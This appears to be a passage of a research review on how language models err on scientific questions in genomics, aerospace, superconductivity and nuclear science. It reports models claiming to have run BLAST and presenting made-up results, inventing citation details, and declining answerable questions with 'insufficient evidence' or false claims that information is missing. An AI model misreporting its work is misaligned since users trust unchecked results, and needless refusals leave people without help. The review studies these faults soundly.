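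To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether, within a single task, a model's disclaimers fell on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The alignment tasks can't show this because a model without tools would get nearly all of those questions wrong, so nearly every disclaimer would be warranted under either explanation. A better test would be a task on which models know some of the answers, such as naming the genes linked to a disease.

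Models don't always give a disclaimer when they are shown raw DNA, either. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-4.1 sometimes claimed to have run BLAST and presented made-up results. A made-up BLAST result is worse than an ordinary wrong answer because the user has reason to think the answer has already been checked.

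A model that gave a disclaimer whenever it saw raw DNA would decline some questions it had a fair chance of getting right. *GenomeQA* (2026) tested six leading models on DNA sequences and found that they often beat random guessing, especially when the answer depended on short patterns or on the share of G and C letters. They did worse when the question required several steps of inference.

### Wrong identifiers and working code

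Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, tested gene name conversion in the other direction, from symbols to Ensembl identifiers. He prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination", which implies that a model perceives something. In January 2025 he tested the free versions of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. On average, they got 5% of the human gene identifiers right.

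Some of the wrong identifiers did not exist, but most belonged to other genes. For the gene ZNF267, Grok gave the identifier of IL13. Looking up a made-up identifier would reveal the error, but looking up Grok's answer would bring up IL13's record, and a researcher converting a long list might never notice.

One of Forero's examples of confabulation is more like a disclaimer. Asked for the identifier of SPNS3, Llama replied "Not found", although the gene does have one. GeneTuring would probably count this reply as an admission of incapacity and score it 0, while Grok's would score −1. Llama's reply is still misleading, because it implies that Llama had searched for the identifier.

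All six chatbots wrote working code to graph gene activity on their first attempt, so it may be safer to ask a model for a script that looks up identifiers than for the identifiers themselves. But drawing a graph is a common task. Shang and colleagues found that several models wrote faulty code for DNA alignment, sometimes calling functions that didn't exist, though the failure is at least obvious when code won't run.

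### Gene questions with no recorded answer

Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, tested for hallucination without human graders. They generated more than 540,000 questions from databases of human genes and tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710. Where the databases had no entry for a gene's synonyms or chromosome, the correct choice was "no right answer", and any other choice counted as a hallucination.

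The table gives the percentage of correct choices on these questions for six of the models. For comparison, the last column shows how often they chose the right chromosome for well-studied genes.

| Model | No recorded synonym | No recorded chromosome | Chromosome of well-studied genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.6 | 2.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3 | 90.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 55.6 | 68.8 |
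| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 50.5 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.3 | 23.7 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 40.8 | 63.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models tend to resist hallucination better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o fit that trend, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All 27 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the decline continued in later models.

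GPT-4o's high scores may also be partly due to choosing "no right answer" too readily. If that option was also available on the questions about which chromosome a well-studied gene is on, the same tendency would explain why GPT-4o did poorly on them. Huang and colleagues don't report how often each model chose the option when a real answer existed, which is needed to test this explanation.

The label "no right answer" is also slightly misleading. Every gene has a location in the genome, even if no database records it, so a model that names a chromosome for one of these genes is making an unsupported claim but not necessarily a false one.

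The models did much worse on genes that few people have studied, many of which have only a provisional label beginning with "LOC". GPT-5 chose the correct full name for 99.2% of well-studied genes and 36.2% of the "LOC" genes. Some of the difference may come from the symbols, since an ordinary gene symbol often gives a clue to the full name and a "LOC" number doesn't. Smith and colleagues found a similar gap between popular and obscure topics when they asked models for references.

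When a question had several correct options, the models' choices were usually right, but they tended to miss many of the other correct ones. This is the reverse of the pattern in FrontierMat, perhaps because these questions require recorded facts rather than predictions.

Huang and colleagues also gave the models abstracts of papers about each gene. One task was to describe the gene's functions in the terms of the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. With the abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 26.6 to 37.3 out of 100, but GPT-5's fell from 50.0 to 36.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 47.6 to 25.0. The models seem to have used phrases from the abstracts instead of the official terms. Any description that didn't match an official term counted as a hallucination, so some of the hallucinations may have been accurate descriptions worded differently.

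## Aerospace engineering: NASA scientists review answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked NASA scientists to review language models' answers about the scientists' own papers. Shang and colleagues could check a gene symbol against a database, but no database records whether an answer about a paper on helicopter noise has missed the paper's main point. Cheung and colleagues had covered their three failure patterns in one paragraph, but the aerospace study, published in February 2026, includes the reviewers' original labels, the final categories and a checklist based on them, so readers can see how the taxonomy was built.

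The answers came from a retrieval system built around Mixtral 8x7B, a freely downloadable model from late 2023. Martin-Boyle and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run on local computers, because security rules stop many institutions from sending documents to an outside company. For each question, the software found the 12 sentences in the papers that were closest in meaning to the question, added key phrases from those sentences to the query, and kept searching until it had 60 sentences. The model received these sentences, each with its paper's title and section heading. Its instructions were to answer only from the sentences, cite the paper and section, and say so if they didn't contain the answer.

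### From comments to categories

In the first phase, two experts on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers. Five were about aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, and four were about non-destructive evaluation, which means inspecting materials for flaws without damaging them. The experts then commented on the replies.

The team turned the comments into a taxonomy using open and axial coding. In open coding, a reader goes through the comments line by line and gives each fault a short label in their own words. In axial coding, the readers compare their labels, merge those that mean the same thing and group the rest into categories.

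One question was about the "shake-down" tests of a microphone array, which engineers run before putting equipment into regular use. The reply described a test in which 8 of the 185 microphones needed replacing. The expert commented that this was accurate but omitted the main shake-down test, which taught the engineers most of what they learned about improving the array. In open coding, the expert labelled the reply as incomplete and as a chronological error, while the system's developer, a specialist in language processing, chose "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The kind of chronological error still had to be settled in axial coding. The final taxonomy lists a missing event as a "chronological gap" under incomplete answers, and puts events in the wrong order under a separate category for failures of synthesis.

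Each expert labelled the comments on their own questions, and the developer labelled all 68 sets. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report 49 different labels, 20 of them shared, 15 used only by the experts and 14 only by the developer. (The printed list has 14 expert-only labels, which would make the total 48.) Several of the experts' labels were about whether a fault would mislead a reader, while the developer paid more attention to missed tables, figures and equations.

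Martin-Boyle and colleagues see different priorities in these lists, but some of the differences are only in wording. "Verbose" is on the developer's list, for example, while both sides used "repetitive". The developer was also labelling comments that the experts had written, so "missed main point", which only the developer used, probably began as an expert's complaint.

The whole team, including a third expert who had written no questions, did the axial coding in three two-hour meetings. They dropped the labels about misleading content because almost any fault can mislead and those labels don't show what went wrong.

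For the second phase, the researchers recruited ten more scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, with 10–45 years of research experience. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions, three about each paper and three about all of them together. In two-hour sessions, the scientists read the replies for the first time and said aloud what they thought. They then reviewed the replies with the checklist, which they found tiring. The checklist has 31 questions as printed, although the study's text mentions 34.

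All seven categories came up again in the free comments. Martin-Boyle and colleagues take this as support for the taxonomy, stressing that the categories emerged afresh. But the same team coded the comments and reused its existing labels wherever they fitted, so this was not a very independent test. The new comments did lead the team to add three kinds of hallucination.

### The seven categories

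The taxonomy has 20 numbered patterns. Hallucination is one of them, listed under incorrect answers, and its seven forms also make up a separate category. The last column shows which faults the most experts raised before seeing the checklist.

| Category | Patterns | Raised by the most experts, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Completely incorrect; partially incorrect; contains hallucinations; superfluous content | Misinterpreting the paper, a form of partially incorrect answer (10) |
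| Hallucinations | Forms of the pattern above: invented terms, numbers, equations, technical content, outside knowledge, page or table numbers, and citations | Technical content and outside knowledge (3 each) |
| Incomplete answer | Major omissions; lacking details; failure to connect tables or figures with the text | Missing the main point, a major omission, and lacking details (8 each) |
| Question interpretation | Misinterpreting the question; answering a different question | Misinterpreting the question (8) |
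| Synthesis issues | Failure to link information to the right document; confused chronology; disjointed response; attributing information to the wrong paper | Disjointed response (8) |
| Formatting issues | Verbosity; notation errors; language errors; inconsistent referencing | Verbosity (8) |
| System failures | Limitations of the model; retrieval failures; problems with data structure | Limitations of the model (4) |

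These figures count experts who raised a fault at least once, so they don't show how many of the 120 answers had it. The team also contributed to the complaints about verbosity by instructing the model to give highly detailed, specific and technical replies.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the 188 questions from both phases into 11 types. The four types with the most errors were questions about research methods, critical evaluation, practical applications and the wider context of the research. The team suggests that these are harder because they call for interpretation. But each of the four also had at least as many questions as any of the other seven, so they could have had the most errors even if every type was equally hard.

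Incorrect and incomplete answers made up 59% of the errors on questions about methods. Only nine questions were about how a study was carried out. Of the errors on those, 44% were incomplete answers and 33% were synthesis issues, probably because the steps were scattered through the paper.

### Incorrect, incomplete or both

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the four combinations of correctness and completeness roughly as follows.

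| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Accurate, with enough information | True in general, but without details that a reader needs to interpret or reproduce the work |
| **Incorrect** | Covers every part of the question, but with errors that make it unusable | Leaves out essential information and makes false claims |

The shake-down reply was correct but incomplete, whereas a reply about ultrasonic simulations contained wrong numbers. It gave the simulation's differences as less than 2% from theory and up to 16% from experiment, but the differences in the paper ranged from 1% to 14%. The reply looks complete, so a reader could easily copy the numbers into a report.

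Incorrect answers need checking against the source, while incomplete ones may need only a request for more detail, or software that also extracts tables and figures. The wrong remedy can waste a lot of time. A reader who checked every sentence of the shake-down reply against the paper would find it accurate and might never notice the missing test. Asking for more detail about the simulations could produce more wrong numbers.

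Asking for more detail only helps if the reader suspects that something is missing. One of the ten scientists worried that people who had not read a paper closely could not tell that the system had ignored a whole section.

The seriousness of an omission can also be a matter of opinion. One scientist asked about the main limitations of a method for working out which navigation satellites are visible from a city street. The reply mentioned inefficient calculations and the need for further simplifying assumptions. The scientist wanted it to explain that the number of satellite combinations grows exponentially. If each satellite is either visible or hidden, 10 satellites give 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than a million, so this growth soon becomes the main problem.

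Martin-Boyle and colleagues write that the reply "completely missed" this point, which is a little harsh. According to the reply's last sentence, the method tries every possible combination and may become slow as satellites are added. The reply covered the right problem but not its size, so "lacking details" would describe it better than "missed main point".

### Answers to a different question

Diffractive optics are components that steer light with very fine patterns. One scientist asked how they are made and got a reply about their properties and uses. The scientist said that nothing in it was wrong, "but it's not the question that was asked". Another scientist asked about the results of an experiment and instead got an accurate account of the designers' goals.

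Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this "question redirection". The reader has to compare the reply with the question to catch it, because neither of the remedies above works well. Checking the reply against the paper would confirm each sentence, and asking for more detail could produce more text on the wrong topic. Only one expert raised the fault in the free review, and two more reported it when answering a checklist question about it.

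Eight experts complained that the system had misinterpreted a question. In the first phase, one expert asked how researchers had reconciled real air traffic data with the output of a simulation, meaning how they had converted the two sets of data so that they could be compared. The system explained how the researchers had made the simulation more realistic. The team classed this as misinterpretation, but if the reply accurately described other work in the paper, "redirection" would fit just as well.

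### Invented technical content and citations

The scientist who asked about making diffractive optics also asked what a diffractive optic is. According to the reply, it alters properties of light such as direction and phase, by means that include reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The list leaves out diffraction, the process the component relies on and is named after. The first half of the reply's sentence is right and all the terms are real, so a non-specialist would have little reason to doubt it.

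This is an example of invented technical content, one of the three kinds of hallucination that the team added in the second phase. The other two are invented equations and false statements about the wider field. The team wrote the checklist before adding these kinds, so it has no questions about them. Such questions might have turned up more examples of all three.

One wrong term can also spoil a whole reply. An expert used the abbreviation BVI, for blade-vortex interaction, in a question about the noise a helicopter makes when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", whose initials are BVP, and discussed the wrong type of sound source. The reply ended with a disclaimer that part of the question remained unclear from the context provided, so it combined a fabrication with an admittedly incomplete answer.

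In the first phase, the system often invented citation details, especially when a question covered several papers. It gave real papers the wrong authors, journals and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of articles). It cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

The set-up may have encouraged this. The instructions required the model always to provide specific citations, but the retrieved sentences came with only a paper title, a section heading and an identification number. Unless one of the sentences mentioned an author, journal or page number, the model had to supply it from memory or make it up.

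Even so, only one of the ten scientists in the second phase noticed an invented citation detail in the free review, and only by chance, because the mistake was in the scientist's own name. The scientists did compare the replies with their papers and look closely at numbers, tables and equations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that many of the scientists didn't know that models invent citations, and that checking references takes too long in a timed session.

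The checklist had experts check whether the authors, year, title, journal and DOI in each citation were correct. The results table lists eight experts who then found invented details, but the text lists only five. Those five may be examples, though they aren't labelled that way, and five is the safer figure. Even five is more experts than the checklist added for any other fault, and for most faults it added at most two.

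Some of the gain may have come from reading the replies a second time, because every expert did the free review first and no comparison group reread them without a checklist. Still, the result matters for any taxonomy based on what experts happen to notice, because a fault that reviewers don't think to check for may never become a category, or may look much rarer than it is.

Newer models make up fewer references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier estimates that GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%. Models still often get details of real references wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for full references to 931 papers. The models were given the titles and authors' names and could search the web. They got 83.6% of the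 details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. That share rose to 78.3% when the models revised their references using records that a separate program had fetched from bibliographic databases. Software can therefore largely take over citation checking from experts, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues also propose.

### False claims that information is missing

Most of the scientists preferred an honest disclaimer to an unreliable answer. One praised the system for admitting that it couldn't read a paper's figures instead of guessing the numbers. Another asked whether methods from some of the papers could solve problems in the others, got a long, generic reply, and said the system should have answered "I don't know".

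But the system also gave disclaimers when the answer was in the paper, as in its reply about the microphone array's architecture. When asked how two flap configurations differed in the noise they made, it replied that the specific differences were not explicitly stated, although the expert said they were the entire point of the paper. In the second phase, a scientist asked about the results of an experiment on noise control. The system replied that the paper did not provide specific numerical results, but they were in a table on page 8.

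This can happen in two ways. In a retrieval failure, the software doesn't find the relevant sentences, so the model never receives them. In a model failure, the model receives the sentences but doesn't identify them as answering the question.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues don't clearly separate retrieval failures from model failures. They define a retrieval failure as one in which the retriever did not provide the required context, and they classify the replies about microphones and flaps as retrieval failures. But they explain these replies by saying that the system failed to recognize retrieved content that answered the question, which would be a model failure. The counts don't resolve this, because the results table shows that no expert raised a retrieval failure in the second phase, yet the text gives the results on page 8 as an example of one.

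Reading the 60 sentences that the model received would help show whether retrieval failed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose an open system partly so that they could inspect each stage, but they don't print the retrieved sentences for these replies. A retrieval failure is plausible because the software searched for individual sentences. A paper can describe the design of a microphone array for pages without using the word "architecture", and a table of numbers may contain no sentences to retrieve.

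If the model never received the table on page 8, it could not have given the results, so its disclaimer was warranted even though the system as a whole had access to the paper. It was still false to say that the results were not in the paper. The microphone reply made the narrower claim that the information was not in "the provided context", which may have been literally true.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated the two kinds of failure without having a person read every passage. They used a model to classify whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 human-labelled examples correctly. If the text is sufficient and the answer is still wrong or missing, retrieval did not cause the failure.

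Using this method, Joren and colleagues found that small models, including one from Mixtral's developer, often abstained or hallucinated even when the text was sufficient. Larger models of the time usually did well with sufficient text, but without it they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model failure is therefore also plausible for Mixtral.

Poor retrieval can even stop a model from answering a question it could otherwise answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave small models factual questions along with ten irrelevant passages. The models tended to refuse questions that they could answer without any passages. This probably doesn't explain the disclaimers about the NASA papers, since Mixtral is unlikely to have remembered much about those papers and had instructions not to use its general knowledge.

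The taxonomy also makes it hard to tell how common these disclaimers were. One of the 20 labels shared by the experts and the developer covered refusals to answer because the information was not provided, but the final version has no separate category for them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also left system failures out of the checklist, reasoning that identifying them requires knowledge of language models. Finding the cause of a failure does require that knowledge, but a paper's author can see without it that a reply has wrongly denied that something is in the paper, so the checklist could have included a question about it.

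### An older model and a small group of judges

Mixtral worked from 60 sentences at a time and could not read figures. The leading models of late 2026 can read a whole paper, including its figures, so they should miss fewer tables and sections.

Models still give unwarranted disclaimers, though. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models decades of satellite data and asked how places around the world had changed. For 41 of the questions, such as those about forest loss, the models had to map the changes from the images. On these, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra answered "insufficient evidence" in 46–67% of their attempts, mostly without looking at any images. When they did give an answer, it was right 85–98% of the time.

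The three models may have answered only the easier questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all three of its attempts on nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined. Opus also said the evidence was insufficient in 35 of 36 attempts on a separate set of questions where that was true, so it was not simply more willing to guess.

The NASA study also drew on a narrow group of experts. All were scientists and engineers, and the ten in the second phase came from a single research centre. Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect the broad categories to apply in other fields but think some of the specific patterns would change. Humanities scholars, for instance, might want a pattern for anachronistic interpretations.

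Scientists judging answers about their own papers can spot a missing test that an outside reviewer might never have heard of. But they also know what they meant to emphasize, which may not be clear from the text, and what they meant by their questions. One scientist said the wording of a question might partly explain an unexpected answer. Others set out to make the test difficult, and one wrote deliberately misleading questions. The faults they found are real but may be more or less common in everyday use.

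The scientists also disagreed about how much detail they wanted, with some asking for full technical detail that others called verbose. Some liked it when the system admitted uncertainty, but others found this frustrating when they expected a definite answer. In the second phase, each scientist reviewed only answers about their own papers, and the study includes no statistical measure of agreement between reviewers. A second expert might therefore have found different faults in the same answers.

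## Superconductivity: experts grade what an answer leaves out

In the aerospace study, each scientist judged answers about their own papers, so whether a point counted as missing depended on what that scientist thought important. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) asked six systems questions about a whole field. For one question, they printed the points that a panel of experts expected, so readers can compare the answers with the list.

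The field is the study of cuprates, ceramics containing copper and oxygen, some of which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures as high as about −140 °C. Physicists have studied them since 1986 with more than a dozen kinds of measurement but still disagree about how the materials work, because each theory explains only some of the results.

### Six systems and a blind panel

Twelve experts recommended 15 review articles. The researchers collected the papers that these articles cite, added 28 more recent ones, and used a language model to separate experiments from theory. This gave them a library of 1,726 experimental papers. The experts also wrote 67 questions, some with widely accepted answers and others about open disputes.

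Guo and colleagues collected the systems' answers in December 2024. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro could search the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies, worked from the library. So did the researchers' own retrieval system, built around Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also returned figures from the papers.

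Nine experts graded the answers as bad (0), ok (1) or good (2) on four criteria. A balanced answer alerts the reader to different views where physicists disagree. A factually comprehensive answer leaves out no known experimental facts, which is a very high bar. A succinct answer is brief and clear, without repetition, and a well-supported one properly cites trustworthy experiments. Two experts also graded the relevance of images from Perplexity and the custom system, the only two systems that regularly supplied them.

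The graders did not know which system had written each answer. This matters because several of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM and Gemini. But the blinding was probably imperfect, because the systems had distinctive styles. NotebookLM, for instance, divided one answer into "Perspective 1", "Perspective 2" and "Perspective 3".

### Ten expected lines of evidence

The question with the printed list asks what evidence supports the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates. Physicists can dope a cuprate by changing its composition to add or remove electrons. In this scenario, at a particular doping level, the material would change from one phase to another even at absolute zero. Fluctuations around that point would explain some of its strange behaviour at higher temperatures. The prompt also asked for experimental references, links and a concise answer.

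The table compares the experts' ten lines of evidence with the full answers from NotebookLM and the custom system, which Guo and colleagues present as the best.

| Evidence the experts expected | Covered by |
|---|---|
| A peak in specific heat at low temperature | Both |
| Resistance proportional to temperature, down to low temperatures | Both |
| A change in the density of charge carriers from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping | Both, but only vaguely |
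| A peak in the Hall number, a measure of carrier density, as the temperature approaches zero | Neither |
| A sharp rise in the electrons' effective mass, measured from quantum oscillations | Neither |
| Responses that depend on the ratio of frequency to temperature | Neither |
| Fermi arcs, which are fragments of the boundary between filled and empty electron states, joining into a complete boundary | Neither |
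| Correlation lengths measured by X-ray diffraction | Neither |
| Kinks in ultrasound measurements | Neither |
| A large thermopower (voltage produced by a temperature difference) at low temperature | Neither |

Each answer clearly covers two of the ten. Both also mention a change in the Hall coefficient but omit the change in carrier density that makes it informative. The custom system mentions an increase in electron mass, but bases this on specific heat rather than quantum oscillations.

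Both answers also contain relevant material that isn't on the list. The custom system's answer describes experiments on electron-doped cuprates in which magnetic order disappears above a critical doping, and adds that the evidence in hole-doped cuprates is less direct. A grader who only ticked off the ten expected points would give no credit for this material.

Even a concise answer could have named all ten lines of evidence, since the experts' list takes up about 65 words. NotebookLM's answer is about 700 words long and mentions resistance in three separate sections, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

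Guo and colleagues also found that the systems' library contained key papers that the answers didn't use, and that these papers never explicitly mention quantum critical points. A physicist knows that they are relevant to the question anyway, but software that searches for similar wording can easily miss them.

### Grading by expected points

Graders have counted expected points since before language models could write long answers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from a 2003 question-answering competition, in which an assessor lists "nuggets", facts simple enough to mark as present or absent. A good answer must include the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" ones are welcome but unnecessary. In the 2024 competition that Pradeep and colleagues studied, answers were limited to 400 words, so a system that included too many minor facts risked having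 no room for vital ones.

Pradeep and colleagues had a language model write the nuggets and judge whether each answer contained them. The resulting scores ranked whole systems in much the same order as human assessors' scores did, but agreement on individual questions was weaker. The model also tended to judge answers more strictly than the human assessors did.

Some tests give each expected point a weight. *ResearcherBench*, as *Autorubric* (2026) describes it, has 65 questions with an average of 14.3 expected points each. Minor details have a weight of 1, supporting points 2 and core findings 3. The score is the total weight of the expected points that the answer includes, divided by the total weight of all of them.

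The choice of weights can change an answer's score a lot. With equal weights, an answer that covers only specific heat and resistance gets 2 out of 10, or 20%. If those two points are core findings with a weight of 3 and the other eight each have a weight of 1, the same answer gets 6 out of 14, or 43%. Guo and colleagues' list has no weights, so it doesn't show which omissions the experts thought most serious.

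The score also depends on who writes the list. For *OpenScholar* (2024), a study of a system that writes literature reviews, two annotators independently listed the points they expected in answers to ten computer science questions. When a model graded the same answers against each list, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only about 0.6 (1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly). A different panel of cuprate experts might therefore have written a somewhat different list.

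The graders in the superconductivity study gave each answer a single grade for comprehensiveness rather than counting points. One expert could therefore grade an answer with two of ten expected points "ok" while another graded it "bad".

### How the systems ranked

The table shows the approximate ranking on each criterion, with 1 as the best. It combines the study's significance tests with the summary in Venugopalan and Kim (2026), *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, a blog post by two of the researchers. The tests measure how clearly each system's grades differed from those of NotebookLM and the custom system. A range means the order within it is unclear.

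| System | Balanced perspective | Comprehensiveness | Supporting evidence | Succinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Custom system | 2–3 | 3 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Gemini | 2–3 | 2 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 4–5 | 2–4 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 4–5 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| Claude | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2–3 |

The paper says that NotebookLM did marginally better on succinctness than the web systems, but Venugopalan and Kim's blog post calls it the least succinct of the six. The table follows the blog post because NotebookLM wrote about 700 words when asked for a concise answer. If the paper is right, the order in the last column should be reversed.

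Guo and colleagues conclude that the two systems with the curated library outperformed the others, particularly in giving comprehensive and well-supported answers. That is true of NotebookLM, but the evidence is much weaker for the custom system, whose grades for comprehensiveness did not differ significantly from those of any web system.

The custom system seems to have done worse on supporting evidence than the web systems ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. It differed significantly from each of them, and the tests separated top-ranked NotebookLM much more clearly from the custom system than from those three. Guo and colleagues attribute the custom system's weaker text answers to its simple retrieval software.

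### What the curated library improved

The experts commented that the web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes presented speculative theories without warning. Working from a library of selected papers largely avoids these problems. All six systems gave satisfactory answers to a question about the doping at which one cuprate goes through a particular electronic transition, but the two with the library were more thorough and put the numbers in context.

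The library also gave the custom system better images. It returned figures from research papers, while Perplexity often supplied schematic sketches or artistic renderings. But the custom system chose figures mainly by their captions and couldn't interpret the data in them. One question was about the size of vortices, small whirlpools of current that form in a superconductor in a magnetic field. Neither system found the microscope image the experts wanted, whose scale bar shows that the vortices are about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across.

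NotebookLM's instructions may partly explain its advantage, including its high grade for balance. Guo and colleagues told it to summarize the major points of view, prefer experimental results and write for someone with a physics PhD. The custom system's prompt also mentioned different points of view, but the study describes no such instructions for the web systems.

Access to papers may also have helped. Only 765 of the library's 1,726 experimental papers were freely available online, so the web systems may have been unable to read the other 961. A fairer comparison would give every system the same instructions and papers.

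### When leaving out a rival view is an error

NotebookLM's answer about pairing symmetry shows that adding a rival view can make an answer worse. Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs, and the symmetry describes how the pairing varies with direction. In the simplest form of "s-wave" pairing, it is the same in every direction, while in "d-wave" pairing it changes sign between perpendicular directions. NotebookLM correctly said that most evidence for cuprates favours d-wave pairing, but it then presented s-wave pairing as another perspective, based partly on early measurements of electron-doped cuprates.

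Later papers in the library had overturned that interpretation, which NotebookLM included in an attempt at balance. It mentioned other evidence for d-wave pairing in some of these materials, but not that the newer evidence had superseded the old. In the same attempt at balance, it fabricated a claim that neutron scattering was evidence for an s-wave-like result. According to the experts, neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry, and none of the cited references mention it.

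Whether an omission is an error depends partly on the question. Someone who asks what evidence supports a scenario presumably knows that others doubt it, so a short answer can reasonably leave out the opposing evidence. But someone who asks how cuprates superconduct may think that physicists know, and an answer that gives only one theory would mislead them even if it described that theory correctly.

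A model asked to be concise can reasonably leave out the details of a rival theory, but it should still mention that one exists. A sentence as short as "Physicists still dispute this" is enough. This seems compatible with the rubric, under which a balanced answer alerts the reader to other views but need not explain them all. The experts thought NotebookLM's presentation of competing views was occasionally excessive.

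In practice, though, the more comprehensive systems seem to have been less succinct. If Venugopalan and Kim are right about succinctness, the three most comprehensive were also the three least succinct. Evaluators may rate longer answers more highly. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that OpenScholar's reviews averaged 1,447 or 706 words, depending on the version, compared with 424 for reviews by people with PhDs. The researchers attributed OpenScholar's advantage mainly to its greater breadth and depth.

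Extra material isn't always useful. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared references that models from mid-2025 suggested for eight research projects with those physicists chose. Of the 325 papers Gemini suggested, 31% were irrelevant, compared with 6% of the 157 that ChatGPT Deep Research suggested.

Asking for balance may not be enough either. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for three-paragraph reports. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Telling the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts reduced this only to 50.4%. Qwen3-32B's figure rose from 53.9% to 55.8% with more detailed rules about balance.

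These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. If a report says that one source found X and another found the opposite, the scoring can count these as two contested claims, even though the sentence presents both sides. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the detailed rules sometimes raised the score.

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) used a simpler test, in which two documents gave incompatible answers to a factual question. Assefa and Cho told Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, to describe any disagreement before answering, but it acknowledged the conflict in only 35.3% of its answers. Different parts of the model's internal activity tracked which document it followed and whether it mentioned the conflict. By altering the model's activity directly, they got it to acknowledge the conflict in up to 46 of 109 cases where the instruction alone had failed. Much larger models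 may follow the instruction more reliably.

### Measuring the disagreement

Knowing how much support each rival view has helps in deciding which ones belong in an answer. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used models to estimate this for superconductivity as a whole. They selected the most-cited tenth of the papers from each year between 1950 and 2025, about 18,000 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine proposed mechanisms. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

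The most common explanations of superconductivity were magnetic fluctuations, vibrations of the crystal and strong interactions between electrons. Vibrations dominated the early literature, but the field split among competing explanations after the discovery of cuprates. Support for each explanation varied greatly between families of materials, so an answer that gives one mechanism for all superconductors leaves out an important condition.

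The results depend partly on how the papers are weighted. When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques, support grew for explanations of cuprates that involve charge density waves, which are regular ripples in the density of electrons. That may reflect changing opinion, but the weights also favour recent methods.

Cheng and colleagues tested the scoring on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the prompts and abstracts, varying the randomness of the output and switching to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.4. The overall pattern stayed much the same, and switching models made the largest difference. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but all five models, including the original, come from the same company and could share the same mistakes.

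The method also can't always distinguish a paper's findings from its authors' interpretation, or a citation that supports earlier work from one that criticizes it. A theory can therefore gain weight from papers that cite it to reject it.

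## Nuclear science and materials problems: classifications with no place for "I don't know"

The superconductivity experts graded every answer as bad, ok or good, whether or not the system admitted a gap in its knowledge. Two other classifications also lack a category for disclaimers. One is a five-point scale for answers about nuclear science, and the other sorts wrong solutions to materials problems by their cause.

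### A five-point scale

In *NuclearQA*, Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) tested four models on 100 questions that nuclear experts had written from scratch. The questions include how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom contains and why some reactor designs have poison rods. An expert scored each reply from 5 (correct) to 1 (nonsensical or not about nuclear science). The table shows how many replies received each score.

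| Model | Average | Correct (5) | Partially correct (4) | Incorrect but related (3) | Unrelated but about nuclear science (2) | Nonsensical or off the subject (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan T5 | 3.09 | 13 | 13 | 50 | 18 | 6 |
| Llama 2 | 2.90 | 27 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 32 |
| Galactica | 2.84 | 16 | 13 | 29 | 23 | 19 |
| UnifiedQA | 2.02 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 48 | 32 |

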